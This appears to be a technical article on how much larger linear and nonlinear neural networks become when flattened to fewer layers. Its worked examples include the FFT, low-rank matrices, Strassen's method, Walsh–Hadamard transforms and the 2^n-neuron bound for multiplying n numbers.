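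The inputs enter in the order 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. This order comes from writing each position in binary and reversing the digits, so that 1 (001) becomes 4 (100). The reordering adds no synapses, because it only changes which inputs the first factor's weights connect to. *Learning computationally efficient dictionaries and their implementation as fast transforms* (Le Magoarou and Gribonval, 2014) writes out the eight-by-eight matrix and factors it in the same way.

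In *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series*, the 1965 paper that made the FFT famous, Cooley and Tukey already describe the method in terms of a matrix that "can be factored into m sparse matrices", with m proportional to log n. They credit the general method to the statistician I. J. Good. Dao and colleagues restate a more general result: if a linear map can be computed with S additions and multiplications by constants, its matrix has a sparse factorisation with about S non-zero entries, up to a constant factor. With the factors as layers and their non-zero entries as synapses, any fast algorithm of this kind is a linear network with few synapses.

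### Counting the synapses

Each factor has n rows with two non-zero entries each, so it has 2n synapses. With log₂ n factors, the FFT has 2n log₂ n synapses in total. The flattened network is the single matrix F_n with its n² synapses. The flattening cost is therefore exactly

C_s(FFT, 0, 0) = n² / (2n log₂ n) = n / (2 log₂ n).

| n | Factors | Synapses in the FFT | Synapses in the dense matrix | Flattening cost C_s |
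|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 48 | 64 | 1.33 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 20,480 | 1,048,576 | 51.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 41,943,040 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 26,214 |

At n = 4, the hidden layer does not reduce the number of synapses. If time were proportional to the number of synapses, a computation on about a million samples that takes one second with the FFT would take more than seven hours with the dense matrix.

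Lin and colleagues give the cost of flattening as O(n/log n) and then shorten this to "~ O(n)". The shorthand is reasonable for comparing powers of n as n grows without limit, but misleading at practical sizes. For 1,024 samples it gives a cost of about a thousand when the true cost is 51, and for 8 samples it gives 8 when the true cost is 1.33.

The FFT's saving in synapses is polynomial, and no linear network can do better than a polynomial saving. A flat network with n inputs and n outputs has at most n² synapses, and any network that uses all n inputs has at least n, so completely flattening such a linear network multiplies the number of synapses by at most n. Flattening the FFT comes within a factor of 2 log₂ n of this limit. An exponential increase, like the one Lin and colleagues prove for multiplying n numbers, requires nonlinear neurons.

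The value n/(2 log₂ n) is the cost of flattening this particular network. A network that computed the DFT with fewer operations would have a higher flattening cost, and nobody has proved in general that n log n operations are necessary, as Johnson and Frigo (2008) point out in *Implementing FFTs in Practice*. They report that the 1965 algorithm takes about 5n log₂ n real additions and multiplications, and that the best count known when they wrote was only about 25% lower.

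A program also does fewer multiplications than the network has synapses. Half of the weights in each factor equal 1, and the rest come in pairs, ω^k and −ω^k, that multiply the same number, O_k. A program computes ω^k O_k once, then adds it to E_k for one output and subtracts it from E_k for the other. For 1,024 samples this takes 5,120 complex multiplications, a quarter of the number of synapses.

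### Where the saving comes from

The FFT saves work by reusing sums. Step 3 of the derivation shows that X_k and X_(k+n/2) use the same two sums, E_k and O_k. The n outputs therefore require only n/2 different values of E_k and n/2 of O_k, and the network computes each value once and uses it twice. Without this reuse, splitting a long sum into two shorter ones would save no work, because computing each output would still mean adding up n terms.

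The same thing happens at every level below. For n = 8, each neuron in the first hidden layer contributes to four of the eight outputs, and each neuron in the second contributes to two. The connections from any one output back to the samples form a binary tree with seven neurons (counting the output) and 14 synapses. Eight separate trees would have 112 synapses, more than the 64 of the dense matrix. Sharing neurons among the trees reduces this to 48. For 1,024 samples, separate trees would have 2,095,104 synapses, about twice as many as the dense matrix, while the shared network has 20,480.

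Layering alone is wasteful. It helps only when many outputs share intermediate results. For a single frequency component, the best choice is a flat network with n synapses. No deeper network can compute that component with fewer, since each of the n samples affects it.

Sharing is possible because the entries of F_n repeat in a regular pattern. Xiao and colleagues note that matrices without symmetry or periodicity, such as the weight matrices of trained networks, allow no such reduction without approximation. A product of sparse factors with S non-zero entries in total has only S adjustable numbers, while a typical dense n × n matrix has n² independent entries.

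### Fewer layers with larger blocks

Between the dense matrix and the full FFT lie networks with a few layers and larger blocks. Suppose n = n₁n₂. Write the position of a sample as j = j₁n₂ + j₂ and the number of an output as k = k₁ + k₂n₁. Johnson and Frigo derive the general split from the product of these two expressions:

ω^(jk) = ω^(n₂j₁k₁) · ω^(n₁n₂j₁k₂) · ω^(j₂k₁) · ω^(n₁j₂k₂).

The second term is always 1 because n₁n₂ = n, so the sum over j₁ doesn't involve k₂, and outputs that differ only in k₂ can share it. The first term gives DFTs of size n₁, the third is a twiddle factor and the last gives DFTs of size n₂. If the samples are arranged in a table with n₁ rows and n₂ columns, the algorithm transforms each column, multiplies every entry by its twiddle factor and then transforms each row.

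As a network, this has one hidden layer of n neurons. Once the twiddle factors are merged into the weights, each hidden neuron has n₁ incoming synapses and each output has n₂, for a total of n(n₁ + n₂). If n is split further, into r₁r₂⋯r_k, the total becomes n(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k), which is the formula Cooley and Tukey published for the number of operations. The sizes r₁, …, r_k don't have to be equal, or powers of 2. *Regular mixed-radix DFT matrix factorization for in-place FFT accelerators* (2025) gives the factorisation for any list of sizes, with one sparse stage for each size and a single reordering. A prime n can't be split, so FFT programs use other algorithms for it.

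For a given number of factors, equal block sizes need the fewest synapses. Splitting 1,024 samples once into even and odd halves gives block sizes of 2 and 512, which need 1,024 × (2 + 512) = 526,336 synapses, about half the dense count. Block sizes of 32 and 32 need 65,536, a sixteenth of the dense count.

With k equal blocks, each has size n^(1/k), and the total is k·n^(1+1/k). For n = 4,096 this gives:

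| Factors k | Block size | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Synapses | Relative to 12 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 0 | 0 | 16,777,216 | 170.7 |
| 2 | 64 | 1 | 4,096 | 524,288 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 8,192 | 196,608 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 12,288 | 131,072 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20,480 | 98,304 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 11 | 45,056 | 98,304 | 1 |

The first hidden layer provides 97% of the total reduction in size. Flattening the twelve-factor FFT completely makes it 171 times as large, but flattening it to one hidden layer makes it at most 5.3 times as large. The second factor could be smaller, because the table lists only one way to build a network of each depth. Pavel Pudlák proved in 2000 that no other construction does much better unless it uses large weights, as Alman (2021) recounts in *Kronecker Products, Low-Depth Circuits, and Matrix Rigidity*.

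Going from six factors to twelve saves nothing. Cooley and Tukey's explanation is that replacing a block of size st with blocks of sizes s and t changes its contribution from st to s + t, which is smaller unless s and t are both 2, in which case the two are equal. For the same reason, the FFT of four samples has as many synapses as the dense matrix. Cooley and Tukey add that blocks of size 3 would be about 6% more efficient than blocks of size 2 or 4, but that powers of 2 suit binary computers better.

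### The price of the extra layers

The twelve-factor and six-factor networks tie for the fewest synapses, but the twelve-factor network has six more hidden layers, each with n neurons. The dense matrix has no hidden neurons, so the FFT saves synapses by adding neurons. An engineer's choice of depth therefore depends on the resources each neuron requires.

On an ordinary computer, a hidden layer takes time mainly because the processor has to move its values in and out of memory. A processor has a small, fast memory called a cache. Johnson and Frigo consider the usual textbook FFT, which completes one layer of butterflies before it starts the next. If the samples don't fit in the cache, the processor has to reload all of them for every layer. If it instead works on blocks as large as the cache, the number of passes through the data falls from 20 to 2 for about a million samples and a cache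 that holds 1,024 of them.

Johnson and Frigo wrote the widely used FFT library FFTW, which chooses block sizes to suit the machine and often uses 32. They found it 5 to 40 times faster than a textbook routine with blocks of size 2, although the two do similar amounts of arithmetic. Larger blocks explain only part of the speedup, since FFTW also uses specially generated code and, in the fastest version, instructions that perform several operations at once. But the gap widened for transforms too large for the cache, as their analysis predicts.

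Programmers of graphics processors have used even shallower networks. *FlashFFTConv* (2023), a method for processing long sequences, splits the DFT into a few large factors. Its three-factor version runs as a single operation, while the four-factor version has to write intermediate results to the processor's main memory.

Xiao and colleagues studied hardware in which neurons use nearly all of the energy. Their chip stores a matrix as the electrical conductances of an array of memory cells. Voltages applied to the rows produce currents that sum along each column to give the matrix product, so the multiplications take very little energy. The chip uses far more energy to measure each summed current and convert it to a digital number, which it must do for every neuron in a layer. Because adding layers reduces the arithmetic but requires more conversions, they recommend splitting a transform only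 until each block fits into one array, which for their chip means 256 points.

For 4,096 samples, ignoring constant factors, two factors of size 64 need 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 conversions, and twelve factors need 49,152. The dense matrix is too large for one array, so the chip would have to divide it among many and convert 16 partial sums for each output, for a total of 65,536 conversions. The best network for this hardware has one hidden layer. For transforms of up to 256 points it has none, because the dense matrix fits into a single array. Depth also improved accuracy when the chip processed a 256-by-256 image. Using 16-point blocks gave a more accurate result than using a 256-point matrix, because shorter sums accumulate less error.

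### Walsh–Hadamard and wavelet transforms

Lin and colleagues state that the argument also applies to variants of the FFT, and they name two. The first, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, is what remains of the FFT after setting every twiddle factor to 1 and leaving out the reordering. Its matrix contains only 1 and −1, and it doubles in size by the rule

H_(2n) = [H_n, H_n; H_n, −H_n],

where the semicolon separates the upper blocks from the lower ones. Statisticians used it before the FFT was well known. In an experiment that tests every combination of three treatments, each present or absent, there are eight results, and the transform turns them into an overall total, the effect of each treatment and the effects of using treatments together. Cooley and Tukey begin their paper with Frank Yates's method for this calculation.

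The synapse counts are the same as for the FFT. For n = 32, Le Magoarou and Gribonval replace a matrix with 1,024 entries with five factors of 64 synapses each, a flattening cost of 3.2. The standard networks with fewer layers are also the same size as before, but Alman found a smaller network for this transform. It has one hidden layer, and its size grows like n^1.476 instead of n^1.5. For 4,096 inputs it needs about 429,000 synapses, compared with 524,288 for the standard network. Pudlák's bound doesn't apply to it because it uses large weights. Alman also shows that the same approach doesn't work for the DFT.

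*Smaller Low-Depth Circuits for Kronecker Powers* (2022) lowered the exponent to 1.443. One hidden layer probably can't bring it all the way down to 1. According to *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (2025), this is impossible if, as is widely conjectured, finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection takes about as long as checking every pair.

The second variant, the fast wavelet transform, is a much weaker example than Lin and colleagues suggest. In its simplest form, the Haar transform, the first step takes the sum and the difference of each pair of neighbouring samples. The differences are final outputs that describe fine detail. The next step repeats this on the sums, and so on until one sum is left. Each step handles half as many numbers as the one before, so the whole transform takes only 4n − 4 synapses.

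The flattened matrix is small too, because most of its entries are zero. An output that describes fine detail depends on only two samples. Each level of detail contributes n non-zero entries, so the matrix has n(log₂ n + 1) of them. For 1,024 samples that is 11,264, which is 2.75 times the 4,092 for the step-by-step calculation.

Even this ratio assumes that finished outputs can skip the remaining layers. In the sparse factors that Le Magoarou and Gribonval write down, every layer must use one synapse to pass on each finished output. The layered network then has 12,286 synapses, and flattening reduces that number by about 8%. Smoother wavelets combine more than two neighbours at each step, but even with connections that skip layers, flattening multiplies the number of synapses by a factor that grows no faster than log₂ n.

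## Which other linear maps are costly to flatten?

The FFT saves synapses because the entries of the Fourier matrix repeat in a regular pattern. Lin and colleagues also discuss low-rank matrices, products of random sparse matrices, and matrix multiplication, where the savings have different causes.

### Low rank

An n × n matrix A has rank k if all its rows are weighted sums of the same k rows and no fewer than k will do. It then factors as A = BC. The k × n matrix C computes k weighted sums of the inputs, and the n × k matrix B combines these sums into the outputs. This network has one hidden layer of k neurons and 2nk synapses. If A has no zeros, the flattened network has n² synapses, so

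C_s = n² / 2nk = n / 2k.

For n = 1,000 and k = 10, the flattening cost is 50. Lin and colleagues conclude that flattening makes the network larger when k is below n/2.

A better choice of factors extends that range. If the k rows of C are taken from A, then k of the outputs are copies of hidden neurons and need only one synapse each, which reduces the total to 2nk − k² + k. For n = 1,000 and k = 500, this is 750,500 synapses, compared with a million for the dense matrix. With these factors, flattening increases the size whenever the rank is less than about n − √n.

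A low-rank matrix may already be sparse, in which case a hidden layer doesn't help. For example, a matrix with k ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank k and needs only k synapses to compute. Low rank also can't explain the FFT, because the Fourier matrix has rank n, so every hidden layer of a linear network that computes it needs at least n neurons.

### Random sparse factors

Let A and B be n × n matrices whose entries are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. We can derive the cost of flattening the network AB in three steps.

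1. An entry of the product is a sum of n terms, A_ik·B_kj for k = 1, …, n. Each term is non-zero with probability p².
2. The entry is zero only if all n terms are zero, which has probability (1 − p²)^n.
3. The product therefore has [1 − (1 − p²)^n]n² non-zero entries on average, while the two factors together have 2pn².

The ratio of these averages is

C_s = [1 − (1 − p²)^n] / 2p.

For p = 0.01 and n = 100, the cost is 0.5, so flattening halves the network. For n = 10,000, the cost is 31.6. As n grows further, the cost approaches 1/(2p) = 50 because the fraction of nonzero entries in the product approaches 1.

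The change depends on the number of connections per neuron, d = np. Each output connects to about d hidden neurons, and each of those connects to about d inputs, so about d² paths lead from an output back to the inputs. Flattening replaces 2d synapses per output with up to d². The two are equal at d = 2, which is the number of connections per neuron in the full FFT. This is why merging neighbouring pairs of FFT factors left the synapse count unchanged.

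For n = 10,000, each output has about 10,000 paths to the inputs, an average of one per input. But random paths often lead to the same input, so they reach only 63% of the inputs. A DFT of the same size with blocks of 100 and 100 also has 100 connections per neuron, but exactly one path joins each input to each output. The DFT's flattening cost is 50.

### Multiplying by a fixed matrix

In the next example, the network receives the n² entries of a matrix M and returns the n² entries of NM, where N is a fixed n × n matrix. Each output is a weighted sum of the n entries in one column of M, so the flat network has n³ synapses. It has only n² different weights, because it applies the same N to every column.

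Volker Strassen found a smaller network in 1969. Divide N into quarters a, b, c, d and M into quarters e, f, g, h, reading each matrix row by row. The ordinary rule for multiplying matrices takes eight products of quarters. Strassen's takes seven:

```
P₁ = (a + d)(e + h)      P₅ = (a + b)h
P₂ = (c + d)e            P₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
P₃ = a(f − h)            P₇ = (b − d)(g + h)
P₄ = d(g − e)

NM =   P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇      P₃ + P₅
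       P₂ + P₄                P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆
```

Since N is fixed, sums such as a + d are constants that can be computed in advance. One layer of the network forms the seven combinations of the quarters of M, seven smaller networks each multiply one combination by its constant, and a last layer adds the results. If the smaller networks work the same way, the number of products at the lowest level is 7^(log₂ n), or about n^2.81. The number of additions grows at the same rate, so the flattening cost grows like n^0.19.

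For small matrices, the extra sums add more synapses than the saved product removes. With n = 2, Strassen's network has 24 synapses and the flat one has 8. If we count one synapse for every term in the sums, a single split reduces the total only for n above 48. For n = 1,024, five splits down to blocks of 32 give 680 million synapses, compared with 1,074 million for the flat network, so the flattening cost is 1.6.

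Later methods lowered the exponent. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that algorithms can approach. Lin and colleagues used the bound ω < 2.3728639, which puts the flattening cost at no less than about n^0.627. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound to 2.371177. OpenAI then proved ω ≤ 9/4 in early October. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof did not construct an algorithm and gave "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) later gave an explicit algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI proved the matching lower bound, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. So ω is exactly 9/4, and the flattening cost grows like n^0.75.

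The lower bound applies when both matrices are inputs, but here N is fixed, and for some N the network can be much smaller. For example, if N is the Fourier matrix, applying the FFT to each column of M takes only 2n² log₂ n synapses.

For almost every N, however, the same lower bound holds. Suppose that networks with S synapses can compute NM for all N near some N₀, with weights that vary smoothly with N. Such a smooth choice exists if small networks exist for more than a negligible set of matrices N. Change N slightly, by a matrix D. To first order, the output changes by DM. This change is also a sum over the synapses, where each term is the change in the synapse's weight, times the signal entering it, times a fixed list of numbers for its effect on the outputs. The changes in the weights depend linearly on D, and the signals depend linearly on M. The sum is therefore a method for multiplying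 two variable matrices, D and M, with S products, and every such method needs at least n^(9/4) products.

### Fast algorithms and sparse factors

If a linear map can be computed in S operations, its matrix can be written as a product of sparse factors with O(S) non-zero entries. Strassen's method is one case of this general result, which Dao and colleagues take from Christopher De Sa and colleagues.

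To see why, we can keep a list of every number the algorithm has computed, starting with the n inputs. Each of the S steps adds αu + βv to the list, where u and v are already on it and α and β are constants. The matrix for a step has rows that copy the existing list and one new row with two non-zero entries. Multiplying the S matrices and then selecting the outputs from the list gives the matrix of the whole map. Together, the new rows contain 2S non-zero entries.

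This count leaves out the 1s that only copy a number from one layer to the next. Copying takes no arithmetic, but it does take synapses in a strictly layered network, which is why the layered wavelet transform was so much larger than the step-by-step calculation. Conversely, applying sparse factors with S non-zero entries takes S multiplications and fewer than S additions. So, if we ignore copying, a linear map is costly to flatten exactly when some algorithm computes it with far fewer operations than its matrix has non-zero entries.

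Computer scientists have found such algorithms well outside signal processing. *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* studies a map that takes one number for each subset of a k-element set. For each subset, the map returns the sum of the numbers for all subsets disjoint from it. With k = 10, there are 1,024 inputs, and the matrix has 3^10 = 59,049 non-zero entries. Handling one element at a time gives ten factors with 15,360 non-zero entries in total, so the flattening cost is 3.8. Two factors that handle five elements each have 15,552 non-zero entries in total, so almost all of the reduction comes from the first hidden layer.

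### Most matrices gain nothing from depth

Fast algorithms exist only for exceptional matrices. For a fixed wiring pattern with S < n² synapses, varying the weights yields a set of matrix products with at most S dimensions inside the n²-dimensional space of all matrices. Such a set has zero volume, just as a surface has zero volume in ordinary space. There are only finitely many wiring patterns, so their sets combined also have zero volume. A matrix with entries drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore needs n² synapses at any depth, with probability 1.

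Depth makes the network for such a matrix slightly larger. Doubling all the weights into a hidden neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so each hidden neuron makes one weight redundant. A network with h hidden neurons therefore needs at least n² + h synapses. By the same reasoning, the improved low-rank network has the fewest synapses possible for a layered network with a hidden layer that computes a typical matrix of rank k. The matrices of rank k form a set of dimension 2nk − k², and the network has 2nk − k² + k synapses, one extra for each of its k hidden neurons.

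The argument applies to matrices whose entries can take any value. If entries can only be 0 or 1, depth helps even for typical matrices, by a factor that grows like log n. For n = 1,024, a deep network can divide the inputs into 128 groups of eight and compute all 256 possible sums within each group, building each one from a smaller sum. Every output then needs only one sum from each group. This takes about 194,000 synapses, while a single layer needs about 524,000 for a random matrix, one for each entry equal to 1. Programmers call this reuse of sums the method of the Four Russians.

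### Is the FFT optimal?

The Fourier matrix is one of the exceptional matrices, but this doesn't settle whether n log n is the best possible growth rate for its network. The answer depends on how large the weights may be. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that n log n is necessary if no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, as Maier (2026) recounts in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. He proved it by tracking the size of a determinant through the calculation.

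1. Write every number on the algorithm's list as a row of n coefficients, one for each input. At the start, the rows form the identity matrix.
2. Let D be the largest absolute value of the determinant of any n rows on the list. At the start, D = 1.
3. A step adds the row αu + βv. A determinant is linear in each of its rows, so one that contains the new row equals α times the determinant with u in its place plus β times the determinant with v. Since |α| and |β| are at most 1, each step at most doubles D.
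4. After S steps, D is at most 2^S. The rows of F_n are perpendicular and have length √n, so its determinant has absolute value n^(n/2). Hence S ≥ (n/2) log₂ n.

The FFT takes n log₂ n such steps, one for each output of each butterfly, so it is within a factor of 2 of this bound.

The bound depends on the scale of the matrix. Dividing F_n by √n gives a matrix that carries the same information, but its determinant has absolute value 1, so the argument gives no bound. The argument also fails if large constants are allowed, because one multiplication by 1,000 increases the determinant a thousandfold.

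For the Walsh–Hadamard transform, the minimum number of synapses at each depth is almost completely known if the weights are bounded. Alman states the lower bound as k·n^(1+1/k)/c² synapses for k factors whose weights have absolute value at most c. When c = 1, this is exactly the size of the standard network with k equal blocks.

### How large weights help

Alman and his co-authors beat n^1.5 with one hidden layer by combining a low-rank matrix with a sparse one. For example, the Walsh–Hadamard matrix for 64 inputs has entries that are all 1 or −1, and a rank-1 matrix can agree with it in 36 of the 64 places in every row. Subtracting that matrix leaves 28 non-zero entries per row, each 2 or −2. One hidden neuron with 64 incoming and 64 outgoing synapses computes the rank-1 part. Another 64 neurons, each with one incoming and 28 outgoing synapses, compute the rest.

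This small network isn't much of an improvement by itself, but repeating its 64-input pattern gives better networks for large transforms. With n inputs, these have about n^(log T/log 64) synapses, where T is the sum over the small network's hidden neurons of √(incoming synapses × outgoing synapses). The standard network uses 64 neurons with one incoming and 64 outgoing synapses each, so T = 64 × 8 = 512 and the exponent is 1.5. The new one has T = 64 + 64 × √28 ≈ 403, which gives the exponent 1.443 in *Smaller Low-Depth Circuits for Kronecker Powers*. Its weights grow with n, because the 2s multiply together when the pattern repeats.

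Leslie Valiant showed in 1977 that no linear network of size O(n) and logarithmic depth can compute a rigid matrix, meaning one that is not the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. Complexity theorists had hoped to apply this result to the Walsh–Hadamard matrix, a natural candidate, but it is not rigid enough for Valiant's argument. Without a limit on the weights or some other restriction, nobody could prove that any explicitly given linear map needs more than a linear number of steps.

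The same decompositions gave small improvements at unlimited depth. Alman and Rao (2022), in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms From Matrix Non-Rigidity*, reduced the DFT to about 3.75n log₂ n real operations, from 5n log₂ n for the 1965 algorithm. In autumn 2026, a series of results slightly lowered the power of the logarithm. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, reached n(log n)^0.99698, which reduces the count for a million samples by less than 1%, ignoring constants.

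OpenAI settled the exponent of the logarithm on 24 November 2026. If arbitrary constants are allowed, the fastest linear algorithm for the DFT takes n√(log n) steps, up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. The result also covers the Walsh–Hadamard transform. According to Maier, the lower bound uses Valiant's idea of splitting a matrix into low-rank and sparse parts. OpenAI showed that any sufficiently small network would give such a decomposition, then ruled out that decomposition using a new measure that combines a matrix's rank with its number of non-zero entries.

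So the FFT is not optimal, and completely flattening the smallest possible network increases its size by a factor that grows like n/√(log n), instead of n/log n for the FFT. For a million samples, the two factors differ by at most four or five times before constants, which OpenAI did not work out. The smaller networks need weights larger than 1, because Morgenstern's bound still holds for weights of at most 1.

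## Why does multiplying n numbers in one hidden layer take 2^n neurons?

Completely flattening a linear network multiplies its synapse count by at most n. Lin and colleagues show an exponential increase for networks with smooth activation functions, using the simple task of multiplying n numbers. A deep network can do this with about 4n neurons, but they prove that a network with one hidden layer needs 2^n.

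### A product gate from four neurons

A neuron only adds up its inputs and applies σ, so a product has to come from the curvature of σ. Near zero, a smooth activation function is almost a polynomial:

σ(u) = σ(0) + σ′(0)u + ½σ″(0)u² + …

The squared term can supply a product, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. Lin and colleagues isolate it with four neurons:

m(u, v) = [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / 4σ″(0).

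Adding σ(u + v) to σ(−u − v) cancels all the odd powers, and subtracting σ(u − v) and σ(−u + v) cancels the constants. This leaves a constant multiple of uv plus terms of degree 4 and higher.

Those extra terms are negligible when the inputs are small. So multiply both inputs by a small number λ and divide the output by λ². The product keeps its proper size, since (λu)(λv)/λ² = uv, while the terms of degree 4 shrink by a factor of λ². As λ goes to zero, the gate becomes as accurate as desired without any extra neurons. (The paper's text has λ going to infinity, but the caption of its figure gives the correct limit.)

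For example, the softplus function ln(1 + e^u) is a smooth approximation of the ReLU with σ″(0) = 1/4. With softplus, the gate's output for 2 × 3 is 3.39 when λ = 1, 5.94 when λ = 0.1 and 5.9994 when λ = 0.01. A smaller λ makes the gate more accurate but requires larger output weights, which grow like 1/λ².

The gate fails if σ″(0) = 0, as with the logistic sigmoid. Adding the same bias to all four neurons fixes this by moving the expansion to a point where σ″ is not zero. Every smooth non-linear function has such a point.

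### A tree of gates

A deep network can multiply n numbers, where n is a power of 2, by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. Each gate has four neurons and replaces two numbers with one, so the tree has n − 1 gates and 4(n − 1) neurons. A gate's output is a weighted sum of its neurons, which the next layer can absorb into its own weights, so the network has log₂ n hidden layers.

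For n = 32, the five hidden layers have 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons, 124 in total. A single hidden layer needs 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 neurons, so flattening the tree makes it about 35 million times as large. Lin and colleagues round the tree's size up to 4n, which is 128, but they print "4n = 160". 160 is 5 × 32, and their drawing of the gate includes a fifth neuron that they say need not be counted.

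### Why 2^n neurons are enough

The four neurons of the product gate cover the four ways of putting plus or minus signs in front of u and v. Each neuron's output weight has the sign of the product of its two signs. The same recipe works for n numbers:

x₁x₂⋯xₙ ≈ Σ s₁s₂⋯sₙ σ(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ) / (2^n σ⁽ⁿ⁾(0)),

where the sum runs over all 2^n choices of signs s₁, …, sₙ = ±1, and σ⁽ⁿ⁾(0) is the nth derivative of σ at zero.

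For n = 3 there are eight neurons. Expanding σ gives powers of s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃, and we can check each kind of term in the cube.

- The term in x₁x₂x₃ has the coefficient 6s₁s₂s₃. Multiplying by the output sign s₁s₂s₃ gives 6 for every neuron, and the eight neurons add up to 48.
- The term in x₁²x₂ has the coefficient 3s₁²s₂ = 3s₂. Multiplying by s₁s₂s₃ gives 3s₁s₃, which is +3 for four of the neurons and −3 for the other four, so the sum is zero.
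- The term in x₁³ has the coefficient s₁³ = s₁. Multiplying by s₁s₂s₃ gives s₂s₃, which also adds up to zero.

The same cancellation removes every term of degree n or less except x₁x₂⋯xₙ, because each of these terms lacks at least one variable. For any such term, the neurons can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the sign of a missing variable. Both contain the term with the same coefficient, but their output weights have opposite signs, so the term cancels. Only x₁x₂⋯xₙ and terms of degree above n remain, and rescaling the inputs by a small λ and the output by λ⁻ⁿ makes the higher terms negligible.

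The sum is also a way to take derivatives numerically. When x₁ is small, the difference σ(z + x₁) − σ(z − x₁) is close to 2x₁σ′(z). Taking a second difference with x₂ gives about 4x₁x₂σ″(z), and n differences give about 2^n x₁⋯xₙσ⁽ⁿ⁾(z). Each difference doubles the number of points at which σ must be evaluated. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same sum, which it calls a central difference scheme, and traces related constructions to work by Allan Pinkus in 1999.

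With the exponential function as σ, the sum equals sinh x₁ · sinh x₂ ⋯ sinh xₙ, and sinh x is close to x near zero. In the flat network, with 32 inputs around 1 and λ = 0.1, every neuron's value is of order 1, but the average of the 2^32 signed values is only about 10⁻³². The values have to cancel to 32 decimal places, while a standard double-precision number holds about 16. In the tree, each gate loses only a factor of about λ², or two decimal places.

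### Why fewer neurons are not enough

For the lower bound, Lin and colleagues consider any network with one hidden layer of m neurons and no biases. Neuron j computes σ(aⱼ·x), where aⱼ·x = a₁ⱼx₁ + … + aₙⱼxₙ, and its output weight is wⱼ. They require the network's Taylor series to agree with x₁x₂⋯xₙ in every term up to degree n. They also assume that the activation function's Taylor coefficients σ₀, …, σₙ are all nonzero. The proof has five steps.

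1. Compare the terms of each degree. For k < n, the terms of degree k must vanish, so Σⱼ wⱼ(aⱼ·x)^k = 0. For degree n, σₙ Σⱼ wⱼ(aⱼ·x)ⁿ = x₁x₂⋯xₙ.
2. Choose a subset S of the variables, and differentiate these equations once by each variable in S. Differentiating (aⱼ·x)^k brings down the factor A_Sj, the product of the weights a_hj for all h in S. The degree-n equation becomes Σⱼ wⱼA_Sj(aⱼ·x)^(n−|S|) = a non-zero constant times the product of the variables outside S. In the lower equations, the right-hand side is still zero.
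3. Arrange the numbers A_Sj in a matrix with one row for each subset S and one column for each neuron. It has 2^n rows and m columns. Suppose the rows are linearly dependent, so that Σ c_S A_Sj = 0 for every neuron j, where the coefficients c_S are not all zero.
4. Let s be the size of the largest subset with c_S ≠ 0. Multiply the equation for neuron j by wⱼ(aⱼ·x)^(n−s) and add up over all the neurons. By step 2, every subset smaller than s contributes zero. Each subset of size s contributes c_S times a non-zero constant times the product of the variables outside S.
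5. These products are all different, so they can't add up to zero unless every c_S for a subset of size s is zero, which contradicts the choice of s. The 2^n rows are therefore independent. A matrix with m columns has at most m independent rows, so m ≥ 2^n.

For the product gate, the columns belong to the weights (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the matrix is

```
no variable    1    1    1    1
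u              1   −1    1   −1
v              1   −1   −1    1
u and v        1    1   −1   −1
```

This is the Walsh–Hadamard matrix, up to the order of its rows and columns. The same is true of the flat network for any n, because its weights are all 1 or −1.

### Which assumptions matter

The 2^n requirement applies only when the inputs vary continuously. One ReLU neuron can multiply n bits, because max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − n + 1) is 1 if all the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues do the same with one steep sigmoid.

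Activation functions with vanishing Taylor coefficients can halve the count. If σ is symmetric, like the cosine, and n is even, then the neurons for s₁, …, sₙ and −s₁, …, −sₙ compute the same value and have the same output weight, so one neuron with twice that weight can replace both. In the extreme case σ(z) = zⁿ, no lower-degree terms need cancelling. The task is then to write x₁⋯xₙ as a combination of as few nth powers of weighted sums as possible, which algebraists call Waring's problem for polynomials. Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita solved it for complex weights in *The Solution to Waring's Problem for Monomials* (2011), and the minimum for x₁⋯xₙ is 2^(n−1) powers. *A New Bound for the Waring Rank of Monomials* (2021) gives a formula with the same result for real weights. For n = 2, the two powers are the squares in uv = ¼(u + v)² − ¼(u − v)².

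Biases can also save neurons. The activation function GELU, which many language models use, has a minimum near u = −0.75, where its slope is zero but its curvature is not. Two neurons with that bias can multiply two numbers, because the terms of degree 1 are already absent and the constants cancel:

uv ≈ [σ(b + λ(u + v)) − σ(b + λ(u − v))] / (2λ²σ″(b)).

The exact figure of 2^n applies only if all the neurons share one bias and the output has no bias. Whatever the biases are, a network whose Taylor series agrees with the product still needs at least 2^(n−1) neurons. Its terms of degree n must be a combination of nth powers of weighted sums, one for each neuron, and by the result on Waring's problem, writing the product this way takes at least 2^(n−1) powers.

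### From Taylor series to errors

In practice, a network needs a small error over some range of inputs, which it could have without having the right Taylor series. Rolnick and Tegmark therefore consider uniform approximation, in which the error must stay below ε for all inputs between −R and R. They ask how many neurons a network needs to meet this bound however small ε is.

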